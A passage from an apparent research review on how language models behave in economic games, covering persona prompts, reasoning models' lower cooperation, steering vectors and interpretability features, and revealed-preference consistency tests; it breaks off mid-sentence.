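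Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, so some personas outside the trusting group must also have split every time. The two Gemma models varied more. The personas classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, while those classed as self-interested or analytical stole most often from a partner who split. Only two personas were classed as analytical, a detached reasoner and a lover of risk, so their results are weak evidence about analytical people in general.

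If the partner always split, a player would earn more by stealing much more often. Stealing fifteen times would earn 75 points, compared with 45 for fifteen mutual splits. But the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini no decision rule, so nobody knows how it would have responded to a steal in each session.

The frequent cooperation also makes it hard to identify the models' strategies. The study's software labels any session without a steal "Always Split", so a reciprocator whose partner never steals gets the same label as an unconditional cooperator. The players also talked before each choice, and Ministral often announced its decision in advance. The study shows that some models rarely steal even when their persona gives them a reason to, but not how firmly they would keep cooperating with a partner who stole.

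Leon and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Sakai and colleagues gave personality traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness led to cooperation in all three, so this effect is not limited to the older models.

It is less clear whether such effects resemble those in people. In a 2011 experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues, which the split-or-steal study cites, personality predicted people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma only when they played for real money. A model's payoffs are hypothetical, so if its choices strongly reflect its assigned personality, it may be following a stereotype that doesn't match how unpaid people play.

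### Telling models that they face themselves

In a public goods game, players see what the others contributed and can respond only by changing their own contribution. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model's role by telling it to prioritize either collective welfare or its own payoff. Neutral prompts omitted that sentence.

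The researchers told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had the collective instruction, the second description lowered contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points per round, depending on the model. When both had the selfish instruction, it raised them by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. (One sentence in the paper says that selfish pairs also gave less, but the table of results and a later passage contradict it.)

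The selfish result makes some sense, because a player that believes its partner will make the same choice can expect 16 points if both contribute everything and only 10 if neither contributes. It is harder to see why a model should contribute less to the common good when it faces a copy of itself.

Both results may also be explained by a weaker role effect when the prompt named the opponent, since contributions moved away from what the role required, whether that meant contributing more or less. Those prompts also put the role sentence after the opponent's name, while the other prompts opened with the role sentence. The researchers then repeated the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on these reminders, and in one game it interpreted them as increasing emphasis on competition.

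In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the differences shrank to less than one point. The role sentence still came second in the prompts that named the opponent, so its position can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the rules may have mattered more, but several things changed at once.

The models also played the end of the game differently from GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiments. Llama 4 often stopped contributing near the end, and Qwen3 tended to defect in the last round. This is the first step of backward induction, but neither model extended the reasoning back to round 1.

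### Reasoning and the common pot

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often contribute less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models without assigning personas. In its one-shot public goods game, four players each either contribute 100 points or keep them. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 50 of their own 100 points. Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then with it, over 100 trials.

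| Models | Contributed, public goods | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Average gift, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, o1** | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 50%, 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking** | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47%, 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, R1** | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking** | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41%, 32% |

Reasoning lowered every cooperation rate, by anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly a hundred. Claude still cooperated almost every time when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning. Except for Claude, each pair compares two separate models, which may also differ in other parts of their training.

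To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in a set number of steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by about 58%. These comparisons keep the model the same but change the task a little. A request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, and when 96 of 100 answers already contribute, almost any change will lower the rate.

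They then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of GPT-4o kept contributing almost all the time, while groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more as they adapted to the group, which settled below 50%. GPT-4o's rate changed more than o1's. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

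In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a more complicated game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, the players first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. They then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, a player could pay one token to make another player gain one token or lose three.

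| Model | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The game is based on a 2006 experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens. All the reasoning models are in the lower half of the table, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so this isn't strong evidence that reasoning makes models more cooperative, but it does make it hard to claim that each additional step of reasoning makes a model less cooperative.

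Punishment can also make contributing the choice that pays most. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 0.23 to its giver, so a player who keeps all 20 saves about 15. But if the other players use six punishment tokens against that free rider, the free rider loses 18. Most of these models, however, preferred rewards to punishment.

### Payoffs or another learned role?

The lower contributions suggest that reasoning helps a model work out which choice maximizes its payoff. O1-mini often gave that explanation, writing in one round that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that its free-riding largely persisted when they changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story, as expected if the model was following payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues,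 2026) reports that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff. A response to incentives is better evidence than a low contribution rate, since a model could defect regardless of the payoffs. The written explanations are weaker evidence because, as Long and Teplica note, other research has found that such reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model reached its decision.

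Reasoning may instead lead the model to take on the role of a game theorist. Li and Shirado's prompts never told the models to earn as many points as possible, so any such goal had to come from training. When GPT-4o listed steps for the public goods game, one list ended with ensuring self-interest. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous at first, and that reasoning methods carry over a competitive outlook from earlier work on poker. The claim about human feedback is plausible, but the link to poker is more speculative. A simpler explanation may be that a payoff table resembles a textbook exercise in which the correct answer is to defect.

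The results from the other games favour this second reading for at least some models. As dictator, DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% on average, about the same as people. In another game, one player took points from another, and R1 could spend 6 points to penalize the taker. It had nothing to gain but did so in all 100 trials, while o1 did so in 59. R1 never contributed to the common pot or cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that only maximized its stated payoff would have kept its points in all four games. R1's choices look more like the expected answer to each game.

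They could also come from a consistent dislike of inequality and an expectation that the other players will keep their points. A player like that would share as a dictator and penalize the taker, but wouldn't contribute to the pot if it expected nobody else to. Asking the model how much it expects the others to contribute, and then telling it that they have all contributed in full, would help separate the two explanations.

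## What changes inside the model when its persona changes?

A model's choices often fit more than one explanation, as DeepSeek-R1's did. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, researchers can also examine how the model calculates its choice from the prompt. They can look for what a persona changes in that calculation, make a similar change directly, and see whether the choice changes too.

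### Activations, features and steering vectors

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model usually spreads an idea over many of them.

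A sparse autoencoder makes the lists of numbers inside a model easier to read. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each list as the sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the text that activates it or the tokens it makes more likely. In Llama, one feature promotes the tokens "split" and "50", and another promotes "zero".

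A feature may be active whenever a model is generous and still not affect its decision. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model with two prompts and copies chosen activations from one run into the other, changing nothing else. If activations from a "selfish" run make a "generous" model give less, those activations affect how much it gives.

A steering vector turns the difference between two conditions into a dial. The researcher subtracts the activations in one condition from those in the other, then adds a multiple of the result while the model answers a new prompt:

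*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the layer's activations, *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which were (2, 5) for a generous persona and (2, 1) for a selfish one. The vector would be (0, 4). If a neutral prompt produced (2, 4), steering at a strength of 0.5 would change this to (2, 6), and steering at −0.5 would change it to (2, 2).

What a steering vector represents depends on the examples used to compute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector for short-sightedness made without personas. The model reads a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, once with each answer filled in, and the vector comes from the difference in the model's activations.

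### The effect of one word

Zhang and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using the dictator prompts that differ by one word. The model gave 46.4% of the money on average with the neutral prompt, 49.1% as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. Nearly all of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts therefore comes from the word "selfish".

"Generous" may have added so little because the default character is already generous. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded three models' activations while they expressed 240 traits, and compared them with those of their ordinary assistant character. "Generous" was among the five traits closest to the assistant character in both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. The study didn't include the smaller Llama, but a similar result there would explain why its neutral and generous gifts were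 almost the same.

To find the features behind the contrast, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the selfish prompt from those for the generous prompt, at the last token of each, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the difference. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the amount of money, the phrasing or the adjectives (such as "prosocial" and "egoistic"). They kept the features that were active in every pair and always pointed the same way, then selected the 2,048 strongest. These are 0.024% of the dictionary's features and lie mostly in the middle layers.

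They also sorted the features by the kinds of question that activate them. "System 1" features were relatively more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and "System 2" features on problems that take several steps, such as school mathematics. The names come from the psychology of fast and slow thinking, but here they describe only which questions activate a feature.

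The table shows what happened when they kept the generous prompt and copied in features from the selfish run.

| Features copied | Average gift | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 together (655) | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| System 2 only (328) | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| System 1 only (327) | 48.1% | −1.0 |
| Random unclassified features (327) | 48.6% | −0.5 |

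The two prompts produced gifts 27 points apart, so the selected features account for about two thirds of the persona's effect. System 2 features clearly matter more on their own, but adding the System 1 features to them nearly doubled the change. Perhaps copying the System 1 features alone does little because later layers can still pick up the word "generous" from the rest of the prompt.

Features that promote words about how to divide money, such as "half" and "zero", had a large effect on gifts, while those that promote emotion words had almost none. This looks more like the model is selecting a rule for splitting money than simulating guilt or kindness. It also exposes a weakness of the patching test, because a feature that promotes "50" is already close to being the answer and would pass even if it had nothing to do with generosity in general.

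### The same vector in other games

Testing the features in other games helps with this problem. Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from the 655 classified features and added it while the model answered neutral prompts. In the dictator game, steering towards "generous" concentrated the answers on an even split, and steering towards "selfish" moved them towards zero. They then used the same vector in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Generous steering also raised ultimatum offers and contributions to the public good, and selfish steering lowered them.

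The vector therefore does more than trigger a memorized reply to the dictator game, but it is less clear whether it represents generosity. With steering, gifts in that game clustered at 50, which is as consistent with a rule of splitting evenly as with generosity.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether steering changes any number the model produces. They applied the vector while the model solved three puzzles with whole-number answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball, so the ball costs 1 dollar. Steering hardly affected the answers.

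This placebo test is useful but fairly easy to pass. Puzzles have correct answers, and steering that changes an open choice may not be strong enough to change an answer to which the model assigns high probability. A better comparison would be an open choice about money that affects nobody else. The researchers tried two of these, an investment in a risky asset and one that pays off after a year, and report that steering affected both. They point out that people's preferences in these areas are often related. But the vector may also just shift responses toward larger or more moderate amounts whenever there is no correct answer.

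In the games where the model gives, sends or contributes money, a larger number is always the more generous answer, so these games can't rule out that the vector only makes the model answer with larger numbers. The prompts never ask how much the model keeps. Asking this would be a simple check, since a vector for generosity should lower that number.

### Talking about forgiveness

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, studied Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model from 2024. They had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma under ten different instructions, five calling for altruism and five for self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs with a clear contrast. Their altruism vector is the average difference in activations between the altruistic and self-interested answers at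 layer 20 of 28.

Without steering, Qwen gave 15 dollars out of 100 as dictator. When steered toward altruism at a strength of 3, it gave 55. Steering away from altruism reduced its gifts only slightly at strengths down to −2, and stronger negative steering made it give more again. At extreme strengths in either direction, its answers became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

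A model that gives only 15 dollars has little room to become more selfish, which could explain a small effect but not a reversal. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness isn't simply the opposite of altruism inside the model. As evidence, they found that Qwen's activations lay at about the same point along the altruism vector with self-interested instructions as with none. In Llama, however, Zhang and colleagues' vector worked well for selfish steering. The contrast they used to build it came almost entirely from the word "selfish", while Qwen's default was already close to self-interest. Each vector may therefore work best in the direction in which its persona changed the model most.

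Steering also changed how Qwen explained its choices. In the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering. The word "kind" went from almost never appearing to appearing about once per answer at a strength of 3. But its wording sometimes changed more than its choices. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose 100 dollars and chose how much to pay back. Between strengths of 0 and 5, its altruism rating tripled while the payment rose by only half.

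The gap between the model's wording and its choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a second vector in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved a player who had broken the model's trust or treated others unfairly. Positive steering made the answers sound more forgiving in all eight, but the choices became less forgiving in the trust games, a punishment game and a game about choosing a partner. In the trust game, the steered model's answers mentioned "rebuilding confidence", and it sent around 30 dollars as a cautious first step. The unsteered model's answers more often expressed sympathy for its partner's difficulties and discussed what it could gain by investing.

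Starting with a small amount isn't necessarily unforgiving, since people often rebuild trust gradually. In the punishment game, the other player had taken 15 dollars too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay 5 dollars to make them lose 15. The model's increased punishment is harder to reconcile with its increased talk of second chances.

Much of this is probably due to the instructions used to build the vector, which were to "emphasize", "advocate" and "encourage" forgiveness in answers that cost the model no money. A vector built this way should capture how the model writes about forgiveness, and its effect on payments may be only a by-product. Researchers who judge a persona by reading a model's explanations can therefore get its behaviour wrong.

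### A separate vector for expectations

A persona may change how much a player cares about others or what it expects them to do, as the example of the selfish ultimatum proposer showed.

Sun and Zhang tried to separate the two by building another vector from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism. They then reversed the roles in the games, so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it. This expectations vector changed the predictions more than the original altruism vector did, and more reliably in the intended direction. They found a similar result for forgiveness.

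They conclude that the model represents its own altruism and other people's at least partly separately. If so, a researcher could hold one steady while changing the other. But the comparison covers only predictions, and the expectations vector may do better there simply because it came from answers that made predictions. The evidence would be much stronger if the altruism vector also had more effect than the expectations vector on the model's own gifts.

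### Larger models

There is less evidence on larger models. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used Llama 3.3 70B as an ultimatum responder. The lowest offers it accepted were about 30 out of 100 without a persona and 10 with an altruistic persona. They also strengthened a feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions".

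Steering made the altruism feature the most active one. With the persona prompt, the most active features stayed closer to those of the model without a persona, so the prompt changed the model's choices without making the altruism feature nearly as prominent. A list of top features is a crude summary, but it suggests that steering and prompting can produce generous-looking choices through different internal changes. If so, successful steering doesn't prove that a persona prompt works the same way.

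Steering also adjusted behaviour more finely than prompting did. Fan and colleagues offered the model a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a coin flip that paid either a prize of varying size or nothing. Without a persona, the model chose the coin flip once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Telling the model that it "barely" liked risk changed nothing, while "slightly" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens. Strengthening two features related to risk lowered the prize needed more gradually, to between 65 and 75 tokens. Tak and colleagues found a similar contrast with emotions, where prompts exaggerated effects that steering produced to a smaller degree.

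The meaning of "altruism" in these experiments remains unclear. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruistic, but a responder who cared only about money would accept it too. They also trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish accepted offers from rejected ones, then used it to steer the model. Since the model tends to accept larger offers, the classifier may have learned to recognize good offers, and steering with it may lead the model to treat a poor offer as a better one.

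Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that cooperation can depend heavily on what the options are called. They tested models without personas in 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. Llama 3 70B and two Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, the models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds.

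The researchers also looked for the source of cooperation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They could move its probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma anywhere from zero to 92.5% by fixing the activations along one direction, at one layer and one token. This precise control isn't evidence of a general motive to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can play it safe by hunting a hare alone. The direction that increased cooperation in the first game moved the model towards the hare. When the researchers repeated the extraction with new prompts, the new direction was almost unrelated to the first and gave them much less control.

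The paper's evidence on larger models comes from reading activations without changing them. The paper argues that the strength of the cooperative signal at the last layer matches how three models behave when they reason before answering. Llama 3 70B doesn't fit this claim. It had the strongest signal of the three, but in the paper's own results it almost always defected when it reasoned.

Poor transfer is a known problem with steering. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites earlier studies in which vectors had harmful side effects or worked badly in situations unlike the ones used to build them. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' vector had consistent effects across several games, which is a fairly good result for an 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody has repeated the full set of tests on a larger model.

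### A motive or a character's answer?

Patching and steering show that these activations influence the model's choices, but not that they represent a motive. A generous character and a selfish one differ in what they care about, but also in the words they use and the answers readers expect from them. Subtracting the activations for one character from those for the other captures all of these differences. The same experiments could succeed even if the model were only predicting what a generous character would say.

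An experiment on a much more capable model suggests that how a model represents characters isn't sharply separate from how it makes its own choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and built a vector for each emotion. They then asked the model, as its usual assistant self, which of two activities it would prefer, and steered it with these vectors while it read some of the options. On the Elo scale used to rank chess players, the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. An activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

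Vectors from stories about other people therefore affected the model's own stated preferences. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these representations follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and don't continuously track the emotional state of the assistant or any other character. If generosity works similarly, a vector from the dictator game may show what is active while the model divides the money, but nothing that persists between decisions.

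Researchers could build the vector without a persona. If a model sometimes gives 50 dollars and sometimes gives less in response to the same neutral prompt, they could compare its activations just before the larger and smaller gifts, and check whether the difference matches the one between "generous" and "selfish". A close match would show that the persona acts on something that already affects the model's ordinary choices. Fan and colleagues came close to this design when they trained a classifier on accepted and rejected offers, but they would need to keep the offer the same.

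## Do a model's choices reveal stable preferences?

Steering experiments require access to a model's activations. Economists who study people can observe only their choices, so they developed tests of whether a set of choices is consistent enough to reveal a preference. Revealed preference means inferring a ranking or utility function that would explain a pattern of choices. The tests also work on language models because they don't depend on how the chooser reached its decisions.

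### What a utility function can explain

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the chooser picks the available outcome with the highest number. Only several choices together can contradict this idea, because some utility function fits any single choice. Suppose a player prefers a 50–50 split to a 70–30 split, 70–30 to 90–10, and 90–10 to 50–50. The number for 50–50 would have to be both higher and lower than the number for 90–10. These choices violate transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C.

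The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies the same idea to choices from a budget. If someone picks one outcome when another would have cost less, they must strictly prefer their pick, since they could have taken the cheaper outcome and had some of the budget left over. GARP rules out any circle of choices that includes such a strict preference.

In the following example, a dictator divides 100 points twice, and the points are worth different amounts each time.

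| | Value of a point kept | Value of a point given | Points given | Dictator gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | $1 | $2 | 20 | $80 | $40 |
| **Task 2** | $2 | $1 | 80 | $40 | $80 |

This player gives more when giving is more expensive. In each task, the outcome chosen in the other task would have cost only 80 points, leaving 20 points to raise both payoffs. The player therefore strictly prefers each outcome to the other, which no utility function that rises with both payoffs can explain.

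Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced them. He also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly choices violate GARP. A score of 1 means no violation. The player above scores 0.80, because the contradiction disappears if researchers count only 80% of each budget when working out what the player could have afforded.

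Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on a GPT model. They gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budget tasks about risky assets, payments now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes, and ran each set 100 times. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the average score was above 0.997 for all four kinds of task. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the 347 Americans whom Chen and colleagues tested on the same tasks.

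This score is impressive for a 2023 model but easier to get than it looks. A model that ignored the prices and gave away 50 points every time would score a perfect 1, because a player who maximises the product of the two payoffs always spends half the budget on each. GPT-4o's habit of giving exactly half would pass for the same reason. *Revealed Rationality* also points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had limited opportunity to make inconsistent choices.

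GARP also doesn't test for any particular preference. A dictator who always keeps everything passes, and so does one who always equalises the payoffs. To find out which preference a consistent model has, researchers need to assume a more specific utility function.

### One gift, many preferences

The best-known function for sharing games comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. For two players, it is

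*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *x* is the player's own payoff and *y* is the other player's. The weight *α* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *β* how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *α*, so being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead.

Take a dictator with 100 dollars who gives *g*, up to 50. The dictator keeps 100 − *g* and is ahead by 100 − 2*g*, so

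*U* = 100 − *g* − *β*(100 − 2*g*) = 100(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*.

Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap by two. If *β* is below one half, every dollar given lowers the dictator's utility, so the dictator gives nothing. If *β* is above one half, every dollar up to 50 raises it, so the dictator splits the money equally. Beyond 50, the dictator loses money and also falls behind, so nobody with this utility function gives more than half. A dictator with *β* exactly one half is indifferent between all gifts from 0 to 50, and is the only one who would give an amount in between.

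An average gift of 28 dollars therefore doesn't identify one preference. It could come from a group in which 56% split equally and 44% keep everything, and the equal splitters could have any *β* from just over 0.5 to just under 1. It could also come from a group in which everyone gives 28, which this formula can't easily explain. In Engel's review of human experiments, about 42% of dictators gave an amount other than nothing, half or everything. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that dictator experiments suggest some people's dislike of being ahead isn't linear. The same ambiguity affects an average over 100 runs of one model and the mixtures of personas that researchers fit to human averages.

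Zhang and colleagues varied the value of a gift across versions of the game, which narrows down the possible values of *β*. If the recipient gets *k* dollars for each dollar given, each dollar given narrows the gap between the players by 1 + *k*, so the dictator gives whenever *β* is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 0.2 when *k* is 4, and 0.8 when *k* is a quarter. A player who gives when *k* is 4 but keeps everything in the plain game, where *k* is 1, must have a *β* between 0.2 and 0.5.

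A poorly chosen game can fail to distinguish between different preferences. *Direct Tests* describes an experiment in which the dictator can leave both players with 10 dollars or give money away, with the recipient getting 3 dollars for every dollar given up. A selfish player gives nothing, but so does a player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, however strong, because any gift would leave the dictator with less than the recipient.

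Combining two games can also show that a formula doesn't fit. GPT-4o's even split as dictator requires a *β* of at least 0.5. The formula assumes that *α* is at least as large as *β*, so GPT-4o should have rejected any ultimatum offer below 25 dollars, but it accepted one dollar. Without that assumption, the formula could fit both choices by describing a player who hates being ahead and doesn't mind being behind. But if researchers revise the formula after every surprising choice, it only summarises what the model did. To show that the preference is stable, they need to fix the weights and then predict choices they haven't yet seen.

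### Token scores as utilities

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*uᵢ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*uⱼ*/*τ*),

where *uᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *τ* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. If "A" has a score of 3 and "B" a score of 2, the odds in favour of A are e¹, or 2.7 to 1, at temperature 1.

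Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that economists already use the softmax formula to describe people's choices. In Daniel McFadden's model, each option has a utility plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a particular distribution, the formula gives the exact choice probabilities. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but researchers can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

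The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a language model produces, including a choice between "the" and "a", so it doesn't show that the scores represent a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave as utilities should.

Their July 2026 study concerns financial risk rather than sharing. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had no personas and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

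| Test | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Choose one of the letters offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| **Monotonicity** | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 |
| **Continuity** | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.00 |
| **Transitivity** | Rank three portfolios without going in a circle | 0.86–1.00 |
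| **Reflexivity** | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a clearly worse third one joins the menu | 0.12–0.92 |

The models did well on the tests about the portfolios' merits and badly on the two about how the menu presents them. Ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3 for reflexivity, meaning they strongly favoured one letter when both portfolios were the same. GPT-4o scored only 0.30 on the independence test, where a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

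Results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix give more cause for concern than the reflexivity failures, which they describe as harmless in the main text because either letter leads to the same portfolio. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded a higher return against more risk and in 42% of pairs that were about equally attractive. Close choices like these reveal the most about how much risk a chooser will accept.

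The researchers averaged out the effect of menu order before scoring every test that compares portfolios, except reflexivity. This is a sensible way to look for an underlying preference, but it means the high transitivity scores describe an average over menu orderings. A user who asks the question once sees only one ordering.

From the same kind of choices, they estimated how much each model dislikes risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, and the most cautious was nearly four times as risk-averse as the least cautious. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. When they then estimated its risk aversion from new portfolios, they got 0.0046 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.00009 for a target of 0.0001. This is good evidence that the method can recover a preference when the model has one. The training also raised the model's reflexivity score from 0.84 to about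 0.99, so sensitivity to position isn't unavoidable in language models.

### The same choice in different words

A preference for one portfolio over another shouldn't depend on whether the prompt describes them in full sentences or a compact list. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings on the seven open-weight models. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 with the original wording to 0.00015 with the compact one, a sixtyfold change, far larger than the differences between models.

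The change is large enough to reverse decisions. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The study's utility function subtracts from the return a penalty equal to risk aversion times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. With the first estimate of risk aversion, the safer portfolio has a utility of 4.8 and the riskier one 2.5. With the second, the utilities are 6.0 and 11.8.

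Llama ranked the portfolios consistently with both wordings, passing almost all the transitivity tests, but the two rankings imply very different attitudes to risk.

Position bias persisted when models reasoned before answering. Among four models that explained their reasoning first, the bias towards one position became three to fifteen times as strong in three and changed direction in the fourth. Estimated risk aversion rose in two models and fell in the other two.

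GPT-3.5's near-perfect GARP scores also depended on how the choices were presented. Consistency dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues changed the price information from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing what the model could afford. It also dropped when they replaced the free choice with a menu of eleven options. Changing the temperature or assigning the model an age, gender, education level or ethnic group made little difference. Other personas may have a larger effect. A 2025 study by Wen, described in *Revealed Rationality*, found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

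A model's choices aren't necessarily inconsistent just because a persona changes them. If a model keeps everything as a selfish person and gives half as a generous one, a different utility function can explain each pattern. The choices conflict only if researchers treat them as coming from one player. Wen's result is a bigger problem for anyone who uses personas to assign preferences, because no well-behaved utility function can explain choices that violate GARP, even if they differ clearly from the choices the model makes without the persona.

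### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

In games with more than one round or player, even consistent choices may not reflect a player's preferences. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single selfish player can sometimes lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equality. A researcher who sees four players contribute nothing can't tell which are selfish and which expect to be exploited. A player may also contribute too little because it overlooks later rounds or repeats its last move.

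In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to separate these explanations using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games of one to five rounds with a partner that followed a fixed rule. The prompt stated the rule, so the model didn't have to guess what its partner would do.

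In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10:

- **Public goods game.** The number was a contribution to the public good.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** The number was again a contribution. If the two players together fell short of a threshold, they risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The number was the effort put into harvesting a shared resource, which could recover between rounds or collapse.

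Choices also had an environmental effect, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens. Abels and colleagues assumed that a player values outcomes according to

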